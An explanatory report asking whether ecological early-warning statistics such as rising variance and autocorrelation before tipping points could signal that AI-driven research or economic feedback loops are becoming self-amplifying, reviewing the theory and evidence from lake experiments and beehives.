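# Early warning signals for the onset of AI-driven feedback loops in research and the economy

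## What is an AI-driven feedback loop, and what would count as a warning of one?

An AI-driven feedback loop is a process in which a gain in the ability or amount of AI leads, through research or production, to a further gain. People who study AI usually have two such loops in mind. In the research loop, companies use AI to do AI research, which produces stronger AI. In the economic loop, AI and machines produce goods and income, and firms spend part of the income on more AI and machines. Both loops already operate to some degree, but nobody knows whether or when either will become self-amplifying, meaning that each gain produces a further gain at least as large, so that progress keeps speeding up without growing inputs from outside.

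Ecologists and climate scientists have long studied a different sort of sudden change. Some lakes absorb pollution for years with little visible effect and then quickly turn murky. Before they shift, some such systems become slower to recover from small disturbances, and statistics computed from ordinary measurements can sometimes reveal this slowing. Could the same statistics warn that an AI-driven loop is about to become self-amplifying?

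### The two loops, step by step

When a badly placed microphone picks up sound from its speaker, the speaker plays that sound back louder, and the cycle repeats until the room howls. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses this example to show that feedback takes time. Each pass round the loop takes as long as sound needs to travel from speaker to microphone, about a tenth of a second over 30 metres, so the volume climbs in steps. Growth in loops that run through AI research also comes in steps, but each step takes much longer.

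The laboratory loop starts with a model, the trained program in an AI system. Researchers use it for part of their work, such as suggesting ideas, writing and running code for experiments, and analysing the results. This helps them find improvements sooner, perhaps a cheaper way to train the next model or a better design for the chips it runs on. They build the improvements into a successor, which is a better research assistant than the old model, and use it in the next round of research.

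Part of each gain can be lost before it contributes to the next one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses the term "operational closure" for the fraction of a possible gain that survives testing, training and release. A model that writes code ten times faster adds little if nobody has time to check the code. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that human review became a new bottleneck as the company's staff produced more code. Research also tends to get harder as it advances, because people find the easy improvements first. In Burtsev's equations, the outcome depends on whether the gain that returns through the loop is stronger than the growing difficulty of the next step.

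A single pass through the loop can take seconds or decades, depending on what the AI is improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the software around a model that feeds it tasks and tools), months for improving pretraining (the long first stage of training), and decades for developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The very short loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly.

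In the more familiar economic loop, a firm uses AI to produce more, earns more, and spends some of the earnings on computing power, which it or its suppliers can use to train and run more AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) connects this loop to the first one, because a richer economy can pay for the computing power and data whose shortage might otherwise stall AI research.

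A more radical version of the loop adds robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that machines have until now needed people to work alongside them, so an economy that kept adding machines eventually ran short of workers. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, that limit would disappear. Doubling the number of factories making AI and robots would double the output of both. If the additional AIs then made production even slightly more efficient, output would more than double, and growth would keep accelerating until natural resources became scarce.

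### Fast, sped up, or self-amplifying

Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have feedback effects and that AI has had them for a long time. Only a change in the loop's strength would therefore be news, and people often mistake other things for such a change.

Rapid progress can happen without a feedback loop. A company that doubles its chip purchases every year will release better models in quick succession even if it never uses AI in its research. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient as evidence of self-amplification.

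Progress that AI has sped up is harder to tell apart from self-amplifying progress, because both involve a feedback loop. Suppose one improvement helps researchers find further improvements worth half as much, those lead to others worth a quarter as much as the first, and so on. The total is twice the original gain, so AI has doubled the yield of the research. But each round is smaller than the last, and the process dies out without new effort from outside. Burtsev simulated a loop that never becomes self-amplifying. In the simulation, AI still reaches broad competence at economically or scientifically useful work about 2.7 years sooner than it would with no loop, and a much higher level about 22 years sooner. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so the results show only that a weak loop can matter a great deal.

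Speeding up progress could also be harmful. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that if AI made research run ten times as fast but changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of human-only progress, and the basic shape of the progress curve would stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues call self-amplification "self-sustaining acceleration", and they require that AI systems be sufficient to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and the computing power for training. Suppose a laboratory stopped adding staff and chips. If its progress kept speeding up, the loop would be sustaining the acceleration by itself, whereas a slowdown would mean that AI had only been helping.

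No laboratory is going to run that experiment, and the onset may be hard to notice. In another of Burtsev's simulations, the loop becomes only slightly self-amplifying, and only until the growing difficulty of research overtakes it. Broad competence still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24. An observer plotting the curve at the onset would have trouble telling it from ordinary acceleration.

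### Why a warning matters now, and how one can fail

The question became pressing during 2026. In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but were getting stronger. In November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Days later Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that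 assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The doubled pace is evidence that progress has sped up, but it does not by itself settle whether the loop has become self-amplifying.

A warning system can give a false alarm, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast, or miss an event, as when the detector's battery is dead during a fire. Making the detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Even a correct warning may come too late to be useful, so its lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, also matters.

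Missing the onset of a self-amplifying loop would be dangerous because safety work and public institutions would not speed up along with AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that AI's abilities could outrun safety research and careful thought inside companies. It also warns that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems, and that a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could end up very far ahead. The onset could easily be missed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed, but that the acceleration shows up once companies' unreleased models are included.

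A false alarm can also do harm. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry that rapid progress could push governments into hasty measures, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI development. A false alarm could prompt the same measures without justification. Anthropic says that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it. If that trigger were once set off by mistake, people would probably give it little weight the next time.

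### Reading the fluctuations, or measuring the change

Any warning of this sort starts from a time series, which is a list of measurements in the order they were taken, such as a person's weight every morning. Over a few months of dieting, the weight drifts downward, and dieters watch this trend. The weight also rises and falls by half a kilo from day to day, depending on salt and water, but dieters ignore these fluctuations.

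Some systems have a resting state, a condition they return to after a small disturbance. For a boat, that state is floating upright. If a wave tilts it, it rights itself. As crates are stacked on its deck, nothing seems to change for a long time, because the boat still floats upright. Then, after one more crate, the next ripple tips it over and it does not come back. The boat has passed a tipping point, a threshold at which a small further change in conditions moves a system into a different state or onto a different course.

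Even before the last crate was loaded, the boat righted itself more slowly after each wave as it grew more top-heavy. A passenger who timed the rolls could have suspected trouble while the deck was still level on average. Similarly, an early warning signal is a statistic of a system's fluctuations, such as how widely they scatter or how closely each value resembles the one before, that should rise ahead of a tipping point because recovery is slowing down.

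A direct indicator measures the change itself. For the laboratory loop, Chan and colleagues propose measures such as how researchers divide their time, how a company distributes its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes to capital. For the economy, the Takeoff Tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve series, including productivity growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The Lab chose these over "more leading, speculative indicators" because it reasoned that a real shift must eventually show up in them.

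Direct indicators are weak as warnings because they tend to appear with the change or after it. Companies also keep some of the best ones for AI research private. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tests of how well AI performs research tasks come earlier, and Chan and colleagues treat them as leading indicators of whether AI could automate the work. But these tests still measure a level of ability and make no use of fluctuations.

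Companies also use the term "early warning", but in a different sense. Anthropic's is a threshold that its models either have or have not crossed, rather than a statistic of fluctuations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later, which illustrates the problem of lead time.

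An early warning signal, if one worked for AI, could appear before the onset of a feedback loop, and perhaps be detected from public data alone, but it would be harder to interpret. If researchers spend half as much time writing code as they used to, that is informative under any theory of feedback loops. But a rise in the variance of a monthly series can have many ordinary causes, and it counts as a warning only if there is reason to think the system is nearing the kind of tipping point at which recovery from disturbances slows.

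## How do the statistical precursors of tipping points work?

Imagine a ball at the bottom of a bowl lined with honey. If someone pushes the ball up one side, it slides back down, and the steeper the side, the sooner it reaches the bottom. The honey keeps the ball from overshooting, because the theory leaves out momentum. As the bowl slowly grows shallower, the ball, like the top-heavy boat, takes longer and longer to recover. If the bowl went flat, the ball would not return at all.

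The ball's position stands for the state of a system, such as the amount of algae in a lake, and the bowl stands for whatever brings the system back after a disturbance. As the bowl flattens, the system takes longer to recover, which is called critical slowing down.

In most real systems nobody needs to push the ball, because weather, accidents and other random events jostle it all the time. The effect of each jolt fades quickly in a steep bowl, but in a shallow one the effects build up, so the ball strays further from the bottom and its position depends more on where it was a moment earlier. An observer who cannot see the bowl can still measure both changes, as a rise in variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each measurement and the one before it).

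### From the bowl to two formulas

Let x be the distance of the system from its resting state. The simplest equation for a jostled ball in a bowl is

dx = −k x dt + s dW

The left side is the change in x over a very short time dt. The term −k x dt pulls x back toward its resting state, more strongly the farther away x is, and k is the recovery rate. The term s dW is the random jolt, where s is the strength of the noise and dW is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance dt.

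Without noise, a displacement shrinks exponentially, with a fraction exp(−kt) remaining after time t, so recovery is slow when k is small.

The variance V follows from a balance. In each short interval the pull multiplies x by (1 − k dt). Since variance goes with the square of x, this removes about 2kV dt of it. Over the same interval the jolts add s² dt. The variance stops changing when the loss equals the gain, so 2kV = s², and

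V = s²/(2k)

For the autocorrelation, take two measurements separated by an interval Δ. The second equals exp(−kΔ) times the first, plus the effect of the jolts that arrived in between. Those jolts are independent of the first value, so the correlation between the two measurements is exp(−kΔ). Lag-1 autocorrelation is thus the fraction of a disturbance that survives from one measurement to the next. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) gives both derivations in full.

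Suppose that s = 1, that we measure the ball's position once per time unit, and that k falls from 1 to 0.1. The variance rises from 0.5 to 5 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90, while the ball's average position stays the same.

The rise in autocorrelation also depends on how often the observer measures. With one measurement every ten time units, the same fall in k would raise the autocorrelation from almost nothing to 0.37. With a hundred measurements per time unit, it would rise only from 0.990 to 0.999, a change that a little measurement error could hide.

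These formulas assume that the system has a resting state and that the jolts are small, because the pull is proportional to distance only near the bottom of the bowl. They also assume that the noise keeps the same strength and character. If s² rose tenfold while k stayed at 1, the variance would again go from 0.5 to 5, but the system would be no less stable.

The balance argument also assumes that k barely changes while the variance settles. The variance takes about 15 time units to come within 5% of its final value at k = 0.1, and about 150 at k = 0.01. Conditions must therefore change slowly compared with the system's recovery, which is harder to satisfy close to the threshold, where the signal should be strongest. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) adds that the data must be good and frequent enough to estimate k, and that conditions must keep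 moving in a consistent direction. The paper notes that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets such requirements.

### Why the recovery rate falls to zero, and who noticed

The recovery rate k falls before a tipping point because the resting state stops being stable there. Small disturbances shrink before the threshold and grow beyond it. Exactly at the threshold they do neither, so k is zero. If conditions change smoothly, k cannot jump to zero, so it must decline beforehand. *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) gives this account of a proof that the ecologist Wissel published in 1984. The proof covers all models built from continuous differential equations.

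Physicists had already observed this slowing of recovery in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Wissel applied the idea to systems such as animal populations, according to a history in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* by Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026). But Wissel's result concerned recovery after a disturbance, and researchers can't disturb an ocean current to measure how fast it recovers. The idea became widely usable only once researchers connected recovery to natural fluctuations. Le Penru and colleagues credit Ives with early work on this in 1995. Held and Kleinen presented a model in 2004 in which autocorrelation rose as a tipping point approached, and Carpenter and Brock presented one in 2006 in which variance rose.

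In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought this work together and went further, arguing that systems near a threshold behave alike whatever they consist of. The same symptoms might therefore precede an epileptic seizure, a market crash and the collapse of a fishery. Without that generality, there would be little reason to look for such signals in AI research, which is very unlike a lake. They called the theory for simple models quite strong, but left open how robust the signals would be in systems with chaos, spatial complexity and large random shocks.

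### The standard procedure

A researcher with a list of measurements doesn't know k or s, and has to look for a fall in k indirectly. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, demonstrated the usual method on simulated data, where they knew the answer. The simulated resource, something like a pasture, collapsed after about 970 time steps of slowly increasing grazing, and they analysed the steps before the collapse.

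They first removed the trend from the data. In a steadily climbing series, neighbouring values are similar simply because of the climb, which inflates the autocorrelation. They smoothed the data with a weighted moving average whose width was 10% of the series, and kept only the departures from the smoothed curve. The width is a judgement call. If it is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations and removes them along with the trend. With the narrowest widths, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) sometimes appeared to fall.

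Next they slid a window of 485 points, half the length of the series, along the departures, covering points 1 to 485, then 2 to 486, and so on to the end. At each position they computed the autocorrelation and the standard deviation. This gave a new series for each statistic, which could be plotted against time.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently a statistic rises or falls over time. It is the number of pairs of values that rise from earlier to later, minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. If the autocorrelations in four successive windows were 0.40, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.60, five of the six pairs would rise and one would fall, so tau would be 4/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises has a tau of 1, and one that always falls has a tau of −1. In the simulated pasture, tau for autocorrelation was 0.94.

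A tau value means little alone because adjacent windows share nearly all their data. The statistic therefore drifts smoothly up or down for long stretches even in a system whose stability never changes, which can easily produce a large tau. The last step is to estimate how large a tau would arise by chance. Dakos and colleagues fitted a simple model with constant properties to the departures, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and analyzed each with the same windows.

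Other researchers scramble the original data instead. A plain shuffle is a poor comparison because it destroys all memory in the series, and almost any real system has some. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a common alternative that randomises the timing of the slow and fast swings in the series but preserves their strength.

For autocorrelation, at most one in a thousand artificial series had a trend as strong as the pasture's, and the result remained significant for every window length and smoothing width tested. For the standard deviation, the figure was about 7 in 100, which misses the usual 5% cut-off. So even with an approaching collapse built in, roughly a thousand evenly spaced observations and no gaps, autocorrelation gave a clear warning but the standard deviation gave only a borderline one. Real records are usually much shorter. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least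 30 to 50 observations per window, so a series needs at least 60 to 100 observations if the window is half its length.

### What a known shock adds

An observer who knows when a disturbance struck and how large it was, perhaps because an experimenter caused it, can calculate k from the recovery instead of inferring it from the fluctuations. If a shock moves the system by ten units and nine remain after one time unit, k is about 0.1. If just under four remain, k is about 1. Scheffer and colleagues point out that an experimental push can be small enough to carry no risk of setting off the transition.

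The main advantage of measuring recovery after a shock is that the result doesn't depend on s, the strength of the noise. A variance of 5 can come from a sluggish system under mild noise or a stable system under strong noise, but after a shock the two recover at visibly different speeds. Autocorrelation also separates them in the equation above, but in practice the jolts themselves can become more persistent, as when heatwaves last longer, and autocorrelation then rises without any change in k. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend backing up variance with measured return rates largely for this reason. However, each shock gives only one estimate of k, so detecting a decline requires several comparable shocks spread over time. The observer must also be able to distinguish each recovery from other changes happening at the same time.

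### Other signals

Some proposed signals come from the shape of the bowl rather than from slow recovery. Many systems with a tipping point have a second bowl, the alternative state, beyond a ridge. As the ridge gets closer, the slope on that side becomes gentler and the ball spends more time there, so the distribution of its positions becomes lopsided, or skewed. If the noise is strong, the ball may cross the ridge and return several times before it stays across, which ecologists call flickering. Dakos and colleagues note that flickering is not strictly an early warning, because the system has already changed state repeatedly by then.

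In a system with many parts, the warning can depend on which variable is measured. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a model of young fish, adult fish and their predators in which the warning appeared only in the number of young fish, and only when the noise acted on them alone. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, explains mathematically how this can happen. Near the threshold, the large fluctuations line up along one combination of variables. Their variance again follows s²/(2k), but s now includes only the noise that pushes along that combination. An observer may therefore see no warning if they track something else or if the noise pushes in other directions.

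The newest approach uses machine learning. Researchers simulate many time series, only some of which tip, and train a neural network to tell them apart. The network can detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation don't capture, and Du Plessis and colleagues report that it may give longer notice. However, it is prone to false alarms on series unlike its training data. Du Plessis and colleagues also find it unclear what a tipping probability of 1 means when future conditions could still change.

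### Which transitions slow down first

Everything above concerns a bowl that flattens. Sudden changes can happen in other ways, and for some of them the theory predicts no warning.

The textbook case is the fold bifurcation, in which the resting state meets the ridge beside it and both vanish. The ball then rolls to a distant state, and restoring the previous conditions does not bring it back. A simple example is dx/dt = m − x², where m is a condition that slowly declines toward zero. The resting state is at √m, the ridge is at −√m, and the recovery rate k is 2√m. Recovery is certain to slow as m declines, but much of the slowing comes late. When m has fallen from 1 to 0.25, three quarters of the way to the threshold, k has only halved.

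If m declines steadily, k² falls in a straight line, so a forecaster can in principle extend the line to zero to estimate when the system will reach the threshold. Du Plessis and colleagues discuss this method and its pitfalls in detail, including conditions that reverse. The system may also tip before or after the threshold. In the simulated pasture, grazing passed the critical level around step 956, and the collapse came about 14 steps later. Strong noise can instead push the ball over the lowered ridge well before the threshold.

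In a transcritical bifurcation, two resting states meet and exchange stability. This happens when a population shrinks to nothing because its death rate has overtaken its birth rate. The stable state is a small surviving population before the threshold and zero after it. The recovery rate again falls to zero, this time in proportion to the remaining distance to the threshold, so slowing down is expected and is easier to notice early. But the population declines smoothly to zero, and Boettiger and colleagues observe that a warning of such a gradual change may be a false alarm for anyone worried about a sudden one.

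A system can also tip without approaching a bifurcation. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished transitions caused by bifurcations, by noise and by the speed of change, and produced all three in a simple model of the global climate.

In noise-induced tipping, the bowl doesn't change shape. An unusually large jolt, or an unlucky run of smaller ones, throws the ball over the ridge. Because k stays constant, there should be no slowing down. The average time to escape depends very steeply on the depth of the bowl relative to the strength of the noise, so an observer who knew both could estimate the risk, but the timing would still be random.

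Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. If someone carries a bowl with a ball in it slowly across a room, the ball stays in. If they jerk the bowl sideways, the ball can go over the rim, even though the bowl always has a bottom where it could rest. Stability is never lost in the usual sense. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports that Ashwin and colleagues therefore saw no reason to expect early warning signals.

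In a step change, conditions shift abruptly and permanently, and the system moves to a state set by the new conditions. Scheffer and colleagues state that early warning signals cannot detect this kind of change. The same is true of a single overwhelming disturbance, such as a huge fire that turns forest into grassland.

Variance and autocorrelation can also fall as a tipping point approaches. This happens when changing conditions narrow the bowl instead of flattening it, so its sides steepen and the ball returns faster. If k rose from 1 to 2 in the earlier example, the variance would halve to 0.25 and the autocorrelation would drop from 0.37 to 0.14. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) works out the mathematics of this case. A researcher who tests only for a rising trend would mistake the fall for a sign of safety.

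Slowing down can also occur without a threshold. Boettiger and colleagues show a model in which prey decline smoothly as predators take more of them. Variance and autocorrelation rise to a gentle peak and then fall, without any collapse. During the rise, an observer could not easily distinguish this from the approach to a collapse. Le Penru and colleagues therefore recommend that, before using any statistics, researchers establish from theory, models or past shifts whether the system has another state to tip into, and by what mechanism it would get there.

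## How well have they worked in lakes and other ecosystems?

Lakes are a fair test of the theory because ecologists already know that many of them can shift into a second state, and often know what causes the shift. The strongest evidence for early warning signals comes from a few small lakes in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, where researchers deliberately drove some lakes into a new state and left a neighbouring one alone. The same statistics have done much worse on lakes that changed without researchers intervening.

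### Turning one lake into another

Peter Lake and Paul Lake were once two basins of a single lake, but an earthen dike now separates them so that scientists can experiment on one side. In 2008 Peter Lake held mostly small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The main fish in Paul Lake was the largemouth bass, which eats small fish. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, set out to give Peter Lake a food web like Paul Lake's, slowly enough to observe the change.

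They first stocked 1,200 golden shiners to make the small fish even more dominant. Then they added 12 adult bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009 to the roughly 39 already there. The extra adults set off a burst of breeding, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young bass. The team expected the small fish to hide in the shallows and dwindle, larger zooplankton to take over the open water, and the algae to rise and fall as the zooplankton grazed on them.

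The researchers tracked the algae by measuring chlorophyll daily in water samples and every five minutes with floating sensors. For each day they computed the variance, the recovery rate and a few other statistics from the previous 28 daily values, so the results never depended on later data. Windows shorter than about 20 days gave very noisy results.

In 2008 the five-minute readings fluctuated similarly in both lakes. In 2009 and early 2010 the variance in Peter Lake was high for long stretches, and the estimated recovery rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again in 2010 until late July. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and algae. The signals therefore appeared more than a year before the transition was complete.

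However, that lead time is measured to the end of the transition rather than its start. The strongest early signals appeared in July 2009, during the summer of the bass breeding boom, so the food web was already changing. Fish counts could probably have given a warning at about the same time.

The team had good reasons to think the signals came from the bass and not the weather. Paul Lake had the same weather and showed no similar signals. In the three summers before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied less, relative to its average, in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake. The team also tested whether a linear process with no threshold could have produced the fluctuations. They could reject that explanation for Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not for Paul Lake (p = 0.184).

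Still, this was one lake, and Carpenter and colleagues wrote that they had created "ideal conditions" for detecting the signals. They changed the lake slowly compared with how fast plankton respond, and sampled it far more often than most monitoring programmes do. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter cautions that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

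### Blooms, and how to decide when to sound the alarm

Later experiments used fertiliser instead of fish. Nitrogen and phosphorus from farms and towns feed cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, which can suddenly take over a lake in a bloom. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, a 2017 conference abstract by Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, reports six whole-lake nutrient additions, each in one lake over one summer, five of which led to blooms. At least one indicator rose before the peak in all but one instance, between 1 and 61 days ahead. The paper that followed, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, reports a warning in every instance, 1 to 57 days ahead. The analysis presumably changed in between, which suggests that at least one bloom was a borderline case.

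These counts slightly overstate how well the signals worked. The team tracked both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation of several measurements, including algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, so each bloom had several chances to produce a warning. A warning one day ahead is also of little use. But larger blooms came after more warnings, which is hard to explain if the alarms were random. The experiments provide very little evidence about false alarms, because only one fertilised lake failed to bloom.

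The standard procedure, with its sliding window and Kendall's tau, measures how strong a trend was over a whole record. But a lake manager needs a rule that gives a yes or no each day. The lake researchers used quickest detection, which aims to spot a change as soon as possible for a given tolerance of false alarms.

In a common version of the method, the observer compares two descriptions of the data: one for a lake behaving normally, and one for a lake close to a tipping point. Each new value yields a ratio, which is how probable the value is under the second description divided by how probable it is under the first. The observer then updates a running score:

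new score = (1 + old score) × ratio

If the ratio is 0.5 on ordinary days, the score settles near 1. One strange day with a ratio of 3 raises the score to 6, but a few ordinary days bring it back down. Four strange days in a row raise it to 6, 21, 66 and then 201, so an alarm set at 100 goes off on the fourth day.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real warnings. A threshold of 100 would guarantee an average of at least 100 days between false alarms if the daily values were independent. They aren't, because neighbouring 28-day windows share 27 days of data, so one unusual week can keep counting as new evidence for most of a month.

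In these experiments, the control lake, Paul Lake, provided the baseline for a normal lake. Comparing the two lakes also accounted for weather that affected both. If a hot spell makes the algae in both lakes fluctuate more, the difference between them stays about the same and the alarm doesn't go off.

Quickest detection depends on a control, which is harder to choose outside an experiment. *Using the Theory of Alternate States in Ecosystems* describes a trial of the method in three unfertilised Ohio lakes in the summer of 2023. With neighbouring East Twin Lake as the baseline, the method raised alarms before the peaks of both blooms in West Twin Lake. East Twin had the lowest and steadiest pigment levels of the three lakes and never bloomed, but nobody could be sure of that until the summer was over.

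### A bloom that researchers stopped

*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017) describes an experiment that tested whether people could use a warning that came in time. The researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake and monitored two others, one that got no nutrients and one that got them continuously. The first lake was again Peter Lake, and *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) gives the details. From 1 June 2015, the researchers added 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre each day, or about 80 grams a day for the whole lake, along with nitrogen. They stopped on 29 June, after the indicators had given warnings.

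The algae soon declined until conditions resembled those in the lake without added nutrients. Meanwhile, a large bloom formed in the lake that kept receiving nutrients. According to the University of Virginia, whose scientist Michael Pace led the study, the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

This is the most encouraging result in the field, because it shows that the signals can leave enough time to act. But acting was unusually easy here, because the researchers were adding the nutrients themselves and could simply stop. Runoff from a valley full of farms can't be stopped in a day. Cutting off the nutrients would presumably have held back the algae whatever had prompted the decision, so the warning contributed the timing. The comparison also rests on only two lakes, one where the researchers stopped adding nutrients and one where they did not.

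The formula for autocorrelation implies that the size of its rise depends on how often the observer measures. Batt and colleagues therefore used the five-minute sensor data from the same summer to recalculate it over a range of time steps, and found that the gap between Peter Lake and Paul Lake rose sharply in a similar way at each one. Measurements spread across a lake's surface can also give a warning. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that variance and correlation between places changed as predicted before an induced bloom, with no visible change in an unenriched reference lake.

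### Lakes that changed by themselves

In 2016 Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues tested early warning signals on ordinary monitoring records in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*. They chose five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States that had undergone sudden, lasting and well-studied changes. Using what ecologists knew about the causes, they picked 14 measurements, such as the biomass of a particular kind of plankton, and obtained 16 time series leading up to a sudden change. They computed the autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and balance between slow and fast fluctuations of each series.

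At least one of the four statistics moved in the predicted direction in 14 of the 16 series. If each statistic were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, this would happen in 15 series on average. Individually, the statistics moved as predicted in 36 of 64 cases, compared with 32 expected by chance. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in 5 series, compared with 4 expected by chance. The comparison is rough because the four statistics are related, but it gives little sign that they did better than chance.

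Gsell and colleagues' significance test supports the same conclusion. They compared each trend with trends in artificial series whose properties did not change. Only 3 of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of these comparisons, and 32 were never significant. The team also shortened the records year by year to see how early a warning would have appeared. In 17 cases, the trend was already in the expected direction in the shortest stretch they analysed, three years, so a manager could not have used it to decide when to act.

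All of these lakes had changed, so the study could not show how often the statistics would give a false alarm. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) included lakes that had not changed in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They collected long plankton records from nine lakes in all, including Windermere in England, Lake Kinneret in Israel and Lake Kasumigaura in Japan.

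O'Brien and colleagues first asked which lakes had passed through the kind of transition that the theory describes. To qualify, plankton numbers had to change abruptly over time, jump when plotted against temperature and nutrients, cluster around two separate levels, and show signs of hysteresis, meaning that the lake takes a different path back when conditions improve. They examined the plant plankton and the animal plankton of each lake separately, and only 4 of the 18 communities qualified. Several changes that earlier researchers had accepted as regime shifts did not qualify. In some lakes the plant and animal plankton had changed in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess, since proof would need experiments or a good model of each lake.

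The researchers had 44 series from communities that went through a transition and 242 from communities that did not. They tried many ways of removing trends and seasons and kept whichever worked best on the lakes with transitions, which favored the signals. Most methods were still right only about 50% of the time, as guessing would be. On yearly data, the best method, which combined several plankton series at once, was right 71% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 87%. The usual sliding window, applied to one series at a time, was right only 29% of the time on the same data.

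O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, one of the neural networks trained on simulated series, and its results depended heavily on how the training data were scaled. One version gave warnings for most series. In monthly data, it caught 92% of the transitions but correctly cleared only 20% of the series in which none was coming. In yearly data, it caught 88% and cleared 6%. A version with rescaled training data gave warnings for few series. It caught 12% of the transitions and cleared 77% of the other series in monthly data, and caught 8% and cleared 97% in yearly data.

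EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it to the system being studied, but O'Brien and colleagues left it untuned because they wanted to know whether it worked in general. That may explain part of its poor performance. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can model a lake well enough to tune EWSNet might learn more from the lake model than from EWSNet.

Marine records also give mixed signals. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* examines two groups of copepods, small drifting crustaceans, before a regime shift in 1988. In one group, the standard deviation rose strongly two years before the shift, though it stayed within its historical range. Autocorrelation fell significantly before or during the shift, regardless of window width. The rise in variance would have suggested that the risk of a shift was growing, while the fall in autocorrelation would have suggested that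 it was shrinking.

### Ten beehives

A November 2026 study of honeybees separates the theory from its practical use more clearly than any of the lake studies. Honeybee colonies can collapse within a year or two of an infestation by *Varroa* mites. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, and a struggling colony should have trouble holding that temperature, so other researchers had suggested that a thermometer in the hive could provide early warning. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) asked whether a colony can tip in a way that slows its recovery, whether anyone could detect the slowing in realistic data, and whether detecting it would help predict which colonies die.

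For the first, they analysed three existing models of a bee colony. The simplest tracks the bees that work inside the hive and the foragers. As foragers die faster, the healthy colony shrinks, and at a critical death rate it disappears. All three models have a transcritical bifurcation at that point, so recovery from small disturbances should slow before the collapse.

Detecting it was harder. They simulated the simplest model at ten death rates, from low to nearly critical, and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. The trends became significant only with about 1,600 days of data, or more than four years, at each rate. A real hive that passed through the same conditions at that pace would take more than 40 years.

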